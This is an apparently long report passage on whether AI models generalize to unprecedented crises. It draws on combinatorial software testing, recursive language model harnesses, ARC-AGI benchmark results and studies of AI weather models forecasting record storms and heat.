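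A training set's variety can also be hard to judge. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of text operations, such as sorting letters and picking out vowels. Different sequences can have the same overall effect, like Ma and Anand's two-step programs that a single operation could replace. Models that gave only a final answer got 70 to 80 percent of new sequences right when training included equivalent ones, and almost none when it didn't. Models that wrote out each step did much better, but both kinds became less accurate as operations appeared in positions, or next to other operations, where they had rarely appeared in training.

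### How many factors cause a software failure

Software testers also face more combinations than they can try, and they have measured how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. The same measurement would be useful for crises. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they studied. In an example from *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012), a failure occurred when the altitude adjustment was at 0 meters and the flow was below 2.2 liters per minute, which a tester who varied one setting at a time could easily have missed.

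Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) summarize NIST's research on software failures as an "interaction rule" that one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved at most six factors. Testing only pairs of factors is not always enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites estimates that testing every pair would find between 50 and 97 percent of faults.

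The rule makes thorough testing practical. If no failure needs more than three factors, a tester only has to try every combination of settings for every group of three factors. A covering array does this with a small set of tests, because each test includes many groups at once.

Twenty crisis factors, each present or absent, give over a million possible scenarios. They form 1,140 groups of three, and each group has eight settings, such as "flood and epidemic but no port closure." A standard mathematical construction fits all 9,120 settings into 40 scenarios, and computer searches have found even smaller sets of scenarios that include them all.

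### Seeing a combination and learning its effect

An array of 40 scenarios would be enough to reveal a failure, but usually not enough to teach a model what each combination does. A software tester can see the program crash and then look for the cause, but a crisis adviser has to know how much harm each combination adds.

If no interaction involves more than three of the 20 factors, the formula for harm introduced earlier has one constant, 20 single effects, 190 pair effects and 1,140 triple effects, or 1,351 unknown numbers. Forty death tolls are too few to determine them, but 1,351 exact death tolls are enough if the scenarios are well chosen, for example by taking every scenario with at most three factors present.

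| Largest interaction | Scenarios needed to include every setting | Scenarios needed to calculate every effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 8 | 211 |
| Three factors | 40 or fewer | 1,351 |
| Six factors | Fewer than 1,000 | 60,460 |
| All twenty factors | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The last column assumes that a learner has only the outcomes and no information about which effects are likely to be zero. A model with some knowledge of the mechanisms would need fewer scenarios, while one learning from real death tolls would need more because they vary randomly. The middle position still looks plausible if each interaction involves only a few factors. About 0.13 percent of the scenarios determine the rest if interactions involve at most three factors, and about 6 percent do if they involve at most six.

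### Where the comparison with software fails

Nobody seems to have measured how many factors usually interact in a crisis, so we don't know which row of the table applies. The rule from software may be a poor guide because many software failures are minor. The worst crises matter most here, and they may be so bad because many conditions coincided, as they did at Bhopal.

Kuhn and colleagues' argument also requires that the software's behavior not depend on complex sequences of events. In a crisis, order matters. An epidemic that starts before an evacuation spreads in the shelters, while one that starts a month later may not. Each group of three has six possible orders, so the 1,140 groups become 6,840. The abstract also limits the argument to variables with a small number of distinct values. "Flood" is not such a variable, because a levee that holds at four meters may fail at five, and both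 scenarios would be labeled "flood."

Somebody must also name the factors before an array can combine them. A software tester can often read a list of settings from the program, but planners in the city with contaminated floodwater would leave the chemical off their list of twenty if they had never thought of it. It would then be missing from all 40 scenarios, and testing all 1,048,576 possible combinations would not add it.

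Finally, NIST notes that software tests normally need an expected output, though some methods can find many faults without one. For a crisis that never happened, the expected output has to come from experts or a simulation. Weather researchers can use physical equations to produce synthetic storms, but no equations predict as reliably whether a frightened town will accept evacuees.

Covering arrays could still improve exercises and training scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues build their scenarios from three yes-or-no questions. With an array, planners could use twenty questions without writing a million scenarios. But in the standard array of 40 scenarios, an average of ten of the twenty emergencies occur in each scenario, which makes them hard to believe.

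## Can breaking a new problem into familiar steps replace training on it?

A model may not need to generalize to a whole crisis if the software around it can break the crisis into steps that each look familiar. Developers would then need to make the model reliable at ordinary steps and teach it to divide a problem into them. Zhang and colleagues argue for this approach in detail. Their experiments use very long texts rather than disasters, but a disaster also produces more text than anyone can read at once.

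### What a harness does

A language model takes in a text, called a prompt, and continues it. A harness is the software that assembles the prompt, runs the tools that the model calls and returns the results. Many harnesses put everything into one growing prompt, including every document the model opens and every command it gives. After many steps, the prompt is a long, tangled record unlike most of the text the model was trained on, and the model starts to fail at steps it could easily do in isolation.

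A recursive language model (RLM) is a harness that keeps most of the material out of the prompt. Suppose a city wants to know how many of 50,000 letters complain about the water supply.

1. The harness stores the letters in a programming environment. The top-level model receives only the question and a note of how much material there is.
2. The top-level model writes code that prints a few of the letters, and plans how to divide the work.
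3. It writes a program that sends the letters in batches to other copies of the model, with a short question about each batch. These requests are called sub-calls. Each copy receives its own batch and question and nothing else.
4. The answers go back into the program, which adds them up. The top-level model reads the total and perhaps a small sample to check.

If the city receives 500,000 letters, the program makes ten times as many sub-calls, but the prompts stay about the same length and the questions get no harder. Every step stays within the model's training distribution, even if it never trained on a task of that size.

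### Tasks much longer than any in training

Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model practiced picking out one of two similar passages in a conversation of up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then had to pick out one of eight in a conversation of up to 4 million.

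They compared the RLM with the same model working alone, with all the material in its prompt, and with two other harnesses. One let the model write programs but not make sub-calls. The other, Pi, resembles the tools that programmers use. In Pi the model can search files and give work to helpers, but can't call the helpers from inside a program. These are the scores on the long versions, from 0 to 1, after training on a mixture of the short ones:

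| Task | Model alone | Programs, no sub-calls | Pi | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right passage in a conversation | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Follow links through a network | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Classify many short questions | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| List pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Pick the best of many answers | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
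| Answer varied questions about documents | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The RLM did best on all six tasks, though it barely beat the model alone on the last one. Programs without sub-calls were nearly enough for following links, because the same short program works on a network of any size. They failed at classifying questions, which requires understanding what each question is about. In Pi, the model learned habits that suited only short material, such as having helpers read a fixed portion of it or writing out long lists by hand.

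Zhang and colleagues also limited Pi to 30 turns and 100 helper calls on most of these tasks and gave a zero to any run that reached a limit, which may explain some of its low scores. Each test had only 20 to 115 problems.

During training, the model alone often scored higher than the RLM on the short tasks. A city that chose its system by those scores could have picked the one that did worse on longer material.

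*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) found a limit to this kind of generalization. Its models were trained to work through nested artificial expressions up to a certain length and depth, then tested on longer and deeper ones. A model that wrote all its reasoning in one sequence got worse on these. A recursive model stayed accurate on all but the longest, where some of the individual steps were longer than any in training. Dividing a crisis into steps would likewise not help a model with a step that is itself outside the range of its training, such as forecasting a record flood.

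### Using a familiar method in a new subject

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a way of dividing work carries over to another subject. In one experiment, a model practiced searching 300 documents for pieces with a similar writing style, then had to search for similar mathematics problems. In another, it practiced finding opinions on Twitter, then had to find errors in chatbot conversations. The RLM transferred best in all three such experiments. The model alone improved in training but transferred poorly, because the new texts looked so different from the old ones.

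The method carried over because the work in both subjects had to be divided in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on eight harder sets of tasks that did not directly share the training tasks' way of dividing the work. With the 30-billion-parameter model, training on the short tasks raised the RLM's average from 15.3 to 22.3 points, which was no better than the 22.6 the model scored alone without extra training. With a stronger 27-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5.

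Zhang and colleagues then designed practice for each set of tasks. They gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, separate examples from each set and asked it to work out a program that would solve them. Claude then used other material, much of it invented, to build practice tasks that the same program would solve. The stronger model trained on worked solutions to these tasks, and its average rose to 58.5. The researchers call the trained model RLM-27B.

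An emergency agency that knows every disaster brings thousands of requests for help could train a system to sort them using invented requests, without waiting for a real disaster. But the designers of the training have to know what kind of task is coming and how to divide it into steps, and nobody may know that before an unprecedented crisis.

Broad practice might substitute for knowing which tasks to prepare for. When Zhang and colleagues trained the weaker model on a much wider range of tasks, its average score on six of the eight sets rose from 19.3 to 31.6, slightly above the 31.0 it reached with practice designed for those sets. Some of that gain came from basic competence, since the untrained model often got stuck in loops and never submitted an answer.

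### The flooded city as a set of sub-calls

Nobody seems to have tested an RLM on a disaster, so applying the design to the flooded city is analysis rather than a finding. Suppose the city gives an RLM 60,000 documents, including residents' messages, clinic reports, shelter floor plans, bus schedules and letters from neighboring towns.

Much of the work consists of answering similar small questions, such as how many people live in a household, whether they can all walk, and whether a road is under water. A sub-call can answer each one without any information about the rest of the crisis. The program then adds up the seats and beds people need and matches them with buses and shelters. This is close to the classification task in the experiments, and it hardly matters that the flood, the epidemic and the port closure have never happened together before.

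The design is weaker when neither of two sub-calls has the fact that links their answers. For example, the copy that reads the floor plans produces the crowding figure, which reaches the copy that estimates infections only if the top-level model requests it and passes it on. Zhang and colleagues instruct the top-level model to request short, structured answers. This keeps its prompt small, but the answers omit details it didn't request.

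An unknown interaction is harder still. For example, one clinic might report that three patients with a mild infection have died, while the fire department reports a broken chemical tank. If the top-level model's only query is the familiar one about how many patients each clinic has and what illness they have, it will get the familiar answer "three, mild infection," which leaves out the deaths.

The system can't solve this by comparing every document with every other, because 60,000 documents make about 1.8 billion pairs. The RLM did well at listing pairs in the experiments, but the task defined what made two entries a pair, so a program could find the pairs once the sub-calls had classified each entry. In the flood, nobody has said that deaths from a mild infection and broken chemical tanks belong together.

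The top-level model can also divide the documents the wrong way. If it sorts them by ministry, no copy of the model reads about the deaths and the tank together. If it sorts them by district, one copy might read about both, but it could miss a shortage of bus drivers that shows up only across the whole city. The right division depends on which interactions matter, and city officials may not know that yet.

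A defender of composition can reply that the top-level model can make more than one attempt. It could sort the documents by ministry and then again by district. It could also prompt every sub-call to flag anything in its documents that is surprising or would change somebody else's plan. That is a familiar task too, and the three deaths would be a good thing to flag. If one document in a hundred is flagged, the top-level model would have 600 short notes, which would fit in a single prompt.

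This would probably catch many interactions that a simple division misses. But telling a model how to divide its work doesn't always help, as Zhang and colleagues found when they combined tasks in sequences of four. RLM-27B had solved 97.5 percent of these tasks separately, so it would be expected to complete about 90 percent of the sequences if the tasks were independent. It completed 55 percent, usually by working through all four tasks in one long record. When a hint told it to solve one task and then pass the rest to a fresh copy of the system, it completed only 47 percent. After training on examples of passing tasks on in this way, it completed 77.5 percent. A model might therefore need practice at looking for surprises across documents, much as models in other experiments needed practice on composed tasks.

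### Puzzles designed to be new

An RLM has all its material at the start, but an adviser in a crisis often has to find out how the situation works. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of puzzles started by the AI researcher François Chollet, test whether models can work out rules they haven't seen before.

In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. Some puzzles combine several rules, which can affect one another. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 3 percent in May 2025. The commentator Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that its successor GPT-5.6 Sol had scored more than 90 percent by July 2026.

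ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. Every game is one that people have solved. The score depends on how many actions a player needs, not just on whether the player succeeds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, used at its launch:

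score for a level = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 percent on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. The score for each level is capped at 100 percent.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent, as rescored in April. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent on one that uses features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels.

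Some of Astra's play looks like the combining of familiar steps that a model would need to solve a new problem without training on it. In a maze game with guards, using a harness that let it run its own code, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote other programs for combat and for guards that move, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Programmers have written route-finding programs for decades, but Astra had to work out the rules of this maze and how the parts fit together.

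### Why the harness changes the score

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had explained why this probably matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, the score on a public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same games.

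So Astra's 99.9 percent should not be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

The two settings contain no information about the games, but other harnesses do. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand, and zero on an unfamiliar game. Its high score mostly reflected what the researchers knew about the first game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

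Memory and tools aren't enough by themselves either. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with both, scored only 5.2 percent on the public games in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

For Astra, what the harness kept between actions mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each one. With its reasoning setting at "none," Astra scored 96.7 percent on the provider's harness, well above its best score on the standard one. This suggests that many of its failures on the standard harness happened because it lost what it had learned, not because it was unable to learn it. ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should succeed with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, people and computer systems also hand work over to one another, and they can lose an important fact if a note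 is poor.

Zhang and colleagues' RLM improved results by giving each sub-call very little to read, while the provider's harness improved them by keeping more of what the model had already worked out. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can read 50,000 letters separately, but the right move in a game depends on what earlier moves revealed. In the flooded city, thousands of separate sub-calls can count the people who need buses, but finding out why patients are dying requires remembering earlier cases and connecting them.

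### How much the puzzles tell us about a crisis

These scores show that AI models can handle at least some new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers designed the puzzles to defeat memorization, ordinary people can solve them, and models that almost completely failed at first now solve most of them. There may still be reasons to doubt that a model could manage an unprecedented crisis, but they have to be more specific than a general inability to combine familiar parts in new ways.

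One such objection is that the puzzles are less novel now. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, although nobody has shown that it did. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over the previous version than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the previous version in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

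Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result might be an isolated setback. The older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite doing far worse overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness too, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Settling the disagreement would take results from many more unfamiliar games.

A more serious objection is that crises differ from games in ways unrelated to novelty. ARC Prize itself says its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful trial can establish a rule. In a crisis, a crowded shelter might avoid an outbreak by luck, and officials would be wrong to conclude that crowding was safe.

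Players can also explore, because a wasted action in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score only slightly. Sending a bus down the wrong road could kill the passengers. The difference is one of degree, since officials can run some low-risk trials, such as testing the floodwater along a route before the buses leave. But they would have to suspect the water first, whereas a player can try every control without a specific reason.

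The games also give clear feedback, since the screen shows the result of each action and the player can tell when a level is complete. But city officials will never see what would have happened under the plan they rejected. If 40 people die after an evacuation, officials may not know whether a better plan would have saved those people or whether staying would have killed hundreds.

Finally, every game is known to have a solution, so a player who is stuck can safely keep looking for one. But the city may have no plan that moves everyone in time and keeps the disease from spreading, and an adviser that keeps searching for one could use up the two days in which a merely adequate plan would have worked.

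## What happens when weather models meet extremes missing from their training data?

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where researchers can test an AI model on real disasters they know were missing from its training data. Most AI weather models learn from the same public data set, ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional weather model. Researchers can look up the heaviest rain or strongest wind that ERA5 contains for any place, whereas nobody could list every flood, epidemic and blockade in a language model's training text. Researchers can also delete storms from the weather data and train a model again.

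The atmosphere produces new records every year, and physics-based models forecast them by solving equations for the motion of air, heat and water. Most learned models contain no such equations. A typical one takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next starting point, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. If a physics-based model forecasts a record that a learned model misses, the record was predictable, and a gap in the learned model's training is a likely explanation for the miss.

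### Removing the strongest hurricanes

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created gaps in the training data. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically plausible but absent from the record. They trained separate copies of the AI weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One copy received all the data, while another was trained without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons. For other copies, they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the copies on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

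On the official scale, a Category 2 storm has sustained winds of at most 110 miles per hour and a Category 5 storm at least 157. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so the copy trained without strong storms had to forecast winds with about twice the force of those in any hurricane in its training data.

It failed to do so. The copies whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean could forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. The model receives information about location, so it could instead have learned that storms in one ocean stay weak.

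In the study's 2024 preprint, all the copies were about equally accurate for global weather. An agency choosing between them by average accuracy would have had no warning that one of them could not forecast the most dangerous storms.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a model can learn from storms in other regions only if those storms develop like the ones it must predict. Severe winter storms in the training data, for example, would not make up for a lack of hurricanes.

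The experiment tested only one model on one kind of storm, and the gap between Category 2 and Category 5 is very wide. A model that fails across that gap might still forecast a storm slightly stronger than any it trained on. The research group's later work leaves that possibility open, although its website, envfluids, says the model can't forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training.

### A record storm in the desert

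In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai, killed five people and caused insured losses of about $3 billion. In some spots, more rain fell in 12 hours than the city normally gets in a year. The 12-hour total, averaged over a square 100 kilometers wide, reached 60 millimeters, while the highest in the training data for that area was 33 millimeters.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined how three AI models had forecast the storm. GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimeters of rain five days ahead and still gave useful forecasts at eight days. FuXi got the timing and location right but predicted too little rain. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), gives more exact figures for GraphCast and FuXi.

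| | Peak 12-hour rainfall around Dubai |
|---|---|
| Highest in the training data | 33 mm |
| April 2024 storm, according to ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

A physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the storm well, so good forecasts of it were not unique to AI. But GraphCast and AIFS had predicted far more rain than Dubai ever received in their training data, and Sun and colleagues wanted to know how.

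They distinguish two explanations for how a model predicts a record local storm. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms in the same area. In translocation, it learns from similar storms, at least as strong, in other places. They call an event a regional gray swan if the training data include such storms from other places, and a global gray swan if it is stronger than any similar event in the data.

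The Dubai storm was a regional gray swan. Sun and colleagues searched the training data between 20 and 50 degrees north for other extratropical cyclones, the large low-pressure systems that bring much of the rain outside the tropics. After they excluded rain from hurricanes, which form differently, many of the remaining storms had brought at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 millimeters in 12 hours. In Dubai, the southerly wind and the humidity were both high but within their local range. Such a strong wind had never carried such moist air there before, so a new combination of familiar conditions produced the record rainfall.

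To find out whether the models could have learned from distant storms, the researchers measured how much a small change in the weather at each point on the globe would alter the forecast for Dubai six hours later. GraphCast relied mostly on nearby conditions, but places from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence. This is indirect evidence, because being sensitive to distant weather at the same moment isn't the same as having learned from a storm in another place and year. A model that applies the same learned rules at every grid point could learn from such a storm even if distant weather had no effect on its forecast for Dubai.

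Sun and colleagues looked for extrapolation in the five strongest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, which brought roughly 90 to 100 millimeters of rain. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimeters, although its training data included even wetter storms. They reasoned that a model that can't reproduce rare amounts within its training range is unlikely to predict amounts beyond it. In the 2026 paper, they also trained models further on altered data, and they conclude that the result is more evidence of translocation.

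The decisive test would be to train GraphCast from scratch without similar storms, as the researchers had done with FourCastNet, but this was too expensive. They found no evidence that the models can extrapolate, but this doesn't prove that the models can't.

### Why a model may forecast too little rain

An AI model can underestimate an extreme even if it has learned how strong such events get, because of how its developers score its forecasts during training. Suppose 60 millimeters of rain will fall on one of two neighboring towns, and the model cannot tell which. Developers often penalize the square of each error. If the model picks a town at random and predicts 60 millimeters there and none in the other, the penalty is zero when it is right and 60² + 60², or 7,200, when it is wrong, for an average of 3,600. If it predicts 30 millimeters for both towns, the penalty is 30² + 30², or 1,800.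 Training therefore favors the blurred forecast, which predicts only half the true peak.

Neural networks also tend to learn large, smooth patterns more readily than small, sharp ones, which is called spectral bias. Both problems get worse as forecasts extend further ahead. For example, FuXi predicted 44 millimeters for Dubai one day ahead, well above the local training maximum, so the lack of heavier local rain in its training data can't fully explain its low five-day forecast. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that blurring could also have hidden some ability to extrapolate in the five strongest storms.

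These problems need different remedies, because better scoring can reduce blurring but can't supply information about storms that never appeared in the data.

### Hundreds of thousands of local records

One well-forecast storm is weak evidence about how well models forecast records in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of record heat, cold and wind over land in 2018 and 2020. They counted a record whenever conditions in a grid cell were more extreme than any in the 1979 to 2017 data for that cell and calendar month. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heat wave can break records in many neighboring cells, so these are not counts of separate disasters.

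The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records, and the records they did predict were not extreme enough.

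The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model that never forecast a temperature above the old record would be at least one degree too low when the weather beat the record by one degree, and at least five degrees too low when the margin was five. The real models behave similarly, though their limit is less strict. HRES showed only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant.

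This comparison could favor models that forecast records too often, because it includes only cases where a record was set. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate.

These results also make translocation look less dependable than it did in Dubai. Few record temperatures are new to the whole planet, and a record January afternoon may be no warmer than an ordinary May afternoon in the same place. If models could freely reuse what they learned about other places and seasons, they should have handled many of these records well. Perhaps the causes of the heat were too different. The study did not sort records by whether the training data included similar events elsewhere, so how dependable translocation is remains uncertain.

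The AI models also tended to make mistakes on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. An agency that consulted all three would not get three independent forecasts. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying on AI alone where the risks are high, and the researchers recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side.

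### Better tracks and weak winds

The models in that comparison each gave a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures that shows how uncertain the forecast is. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these newer models, FGN and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025.

For each storm, they turned the predicted positions into a map of probabilities and checked how much probability lay where the storm actually went. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 percent of the 41 storms they retained, and GenCast did better than it on 78 percent. FGN's average log score was 0.93 better than the ensemble's, so it typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times (e^0.93) as much probability density.

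The two AI models did less well on strength, forecasting peak winds that were too weak at short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent on average. The AI models did largely preserve the relationship between pressure and wind in real cyclones, where lower pressure goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

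Hurricanes are rare but present in the training data of the models Chalumeau and colleagues tested, so good track forecasts in 2025 don't contradict FourCastNet's failure after Sun and colleagues removed every strong hurricane from its training data. Chalumeau and colleagues also had to drop 12 of the 53 storms because at least one ensemble reproduced them too rarely to score. They note that in another benchmark, TCBench, a physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on storm tracks.

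The weak winds may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Developers trained both AI models first on ERA5 and then on data with stronger winds, but the models' forecasts stayed close to ERA5. A disaster archive that consistently undercounted deaths could leave a similar bias in a crisis adviser, and a later correction might not fully remove it.

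Better data seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Learned models can therefore avoid underestimating wind strength, although this was not a test of unprecedented storms either.

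### Making the missing storms

If the record contains no storm of a certain strength, researchers can try to generate one. Hydrologists already do something like translocation by hand, using a method called stochastic storm transposition. They take a storm that occurred elsewhere in the region and place its rain over the river basin they are studying. This gives the basin new extremes, but every storm still has the rainfall pattern of a real one.

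*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates new storms. It uses the same technology as AI image generators and learned from ten years of hourly rainfall estimates for southeast Texas. Given the first hours of a storm, it generates many possible continuations.

To test StormGen on unfamiliar extremes, researchers withheld from training the 96 stretches of the rainfall record with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 percent of these, or about 11, came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

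Tsao and colleagues see this as a sign of some extrapolation, but they set an easier task than Sun and colleagues did. They gave StormGen a general description of an extreme storm to produce, so the model did not have to predict that a storm would become extreme. They also chose the withheld storms by combining duration with peak rainfall, so some may have had a familiar duration and a familiar peak, with only the combination being new.

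From a single hour of Harvey's rainfall, StormGen generated 64 continuations. Their range included the real 24-hour total over two Houston watersheds, which was 168 millimeters in the reference data, but their median was 268 millimeters, or 60 percent too high. StormGen generally makes storms too long and too wet, so planners can use its storms to test flood defenses but not yet to estimate how often such storms will occur.

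Tsao and colleagues also claim that generated storms fill gaps in a short record of floods, but the evidence is poor. They say in their introduction that the share of floods covered rose from 60 to 76 percent, but in their results section that it rose from 72 to 97 percent. The storms they added in that experiment were also altered historical storms rather than storms generated by StormGen.

Hakim and Agrawal relied more on physics in *Gray Swan Factory* (2026). They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves physical equations and adds learned corrections. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which traveled north to Canada in 2022, and searched for small changes to the starting weather that would send it into the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm turned west and reached the coast with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared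 with Sandy's 940. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. In the simulations, four other hurricanes that had stayed offshore also became stronger than Sandy.

Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding atmosphere. When Hakim and Agrawal changed only the hurricane, it followed much the same path as before, but changing only its surroundings produced a weaker version of the new storm. The disaster depended on the hurricane's position relative to a trough, a southward dip in the high-altitude winds, because the two could merge if they met in the right way. The model simulated this interaction from an ordinary hurricane and a trough, without an example of the result in its training data.

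The method shows that such a storm is possible in the model but not how likely it is. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to it, and the trough had to be about as cold as any on record there for the time of year. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Two finer versions gave similar storms, with pressures of 927 and 929, but they could not fully resolve the core either.

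Neither group trained a forecasting model on its generated storms to test whether this improves forecasts of real extremes, though Hakim and Agrawal suggest it as future work. It might help, because FourCastNet could forecast Category 5 storms when its training data included strong ones. But a forecasting model trained on generated storms would also learn the generator's mistakes, such as StormGen's excess rain.

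### A new place or a new strength

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what was new about each event. Models did well in Dubai and with hurricanes missing from only one ocean's training data, where a familiar kind of storm occurred in a new place. That is closest to a new combination in the classification used earlier. FourCastNet failed when the hurricanes were stronger than any in its training data, which is a new magnitude. The local records of heat, cold and wind probably include both kinds of novelty, and the AI models fell further short on events that broke the records by wider margins.

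Even if the river had never risen so high in the flooded city, a model trained on many rivers might therefore forecast the flood well, provided similar rivers had risen that high elsewhere. If none had, planners should suspect that the forecast is too low. They couldn't add a standard correction, because the size of the error depends on how far the river will exceed the record, which is what they need the forecast to find out.

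The studies provide little evidence about the other two kinds of novelty. No new substance or force appeared in the atmosphere, and the interactions in Dubai and in the simulated hurricanes follow from known physics.

### From storms to crises

Language models have one advantage over FourCastNet. It learned only from past weather, while they have also read explanations of why storms strengthen and rivers rise. With the right harness, they can also run a physics-based forecast instead of making their own. A language model advising a city can then get a river's height from a hydrological model rather than extrapolate it, but it still has to recognize that the situation is unusual enough to require one.

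In most other respects, crises are probably harder. HRES can forecast records because air obeys the same physical laws in a record storm as in a mild one. But institutions may change their rules because an event is extreme, as when American states let out-of-state doctors practice during the pandemic. Rules also differ from place to place. A model might learn from an evacuation in which the mayor could commandeer every bus, then recommend the same plan in a city where private companies own the buses and can refuse.

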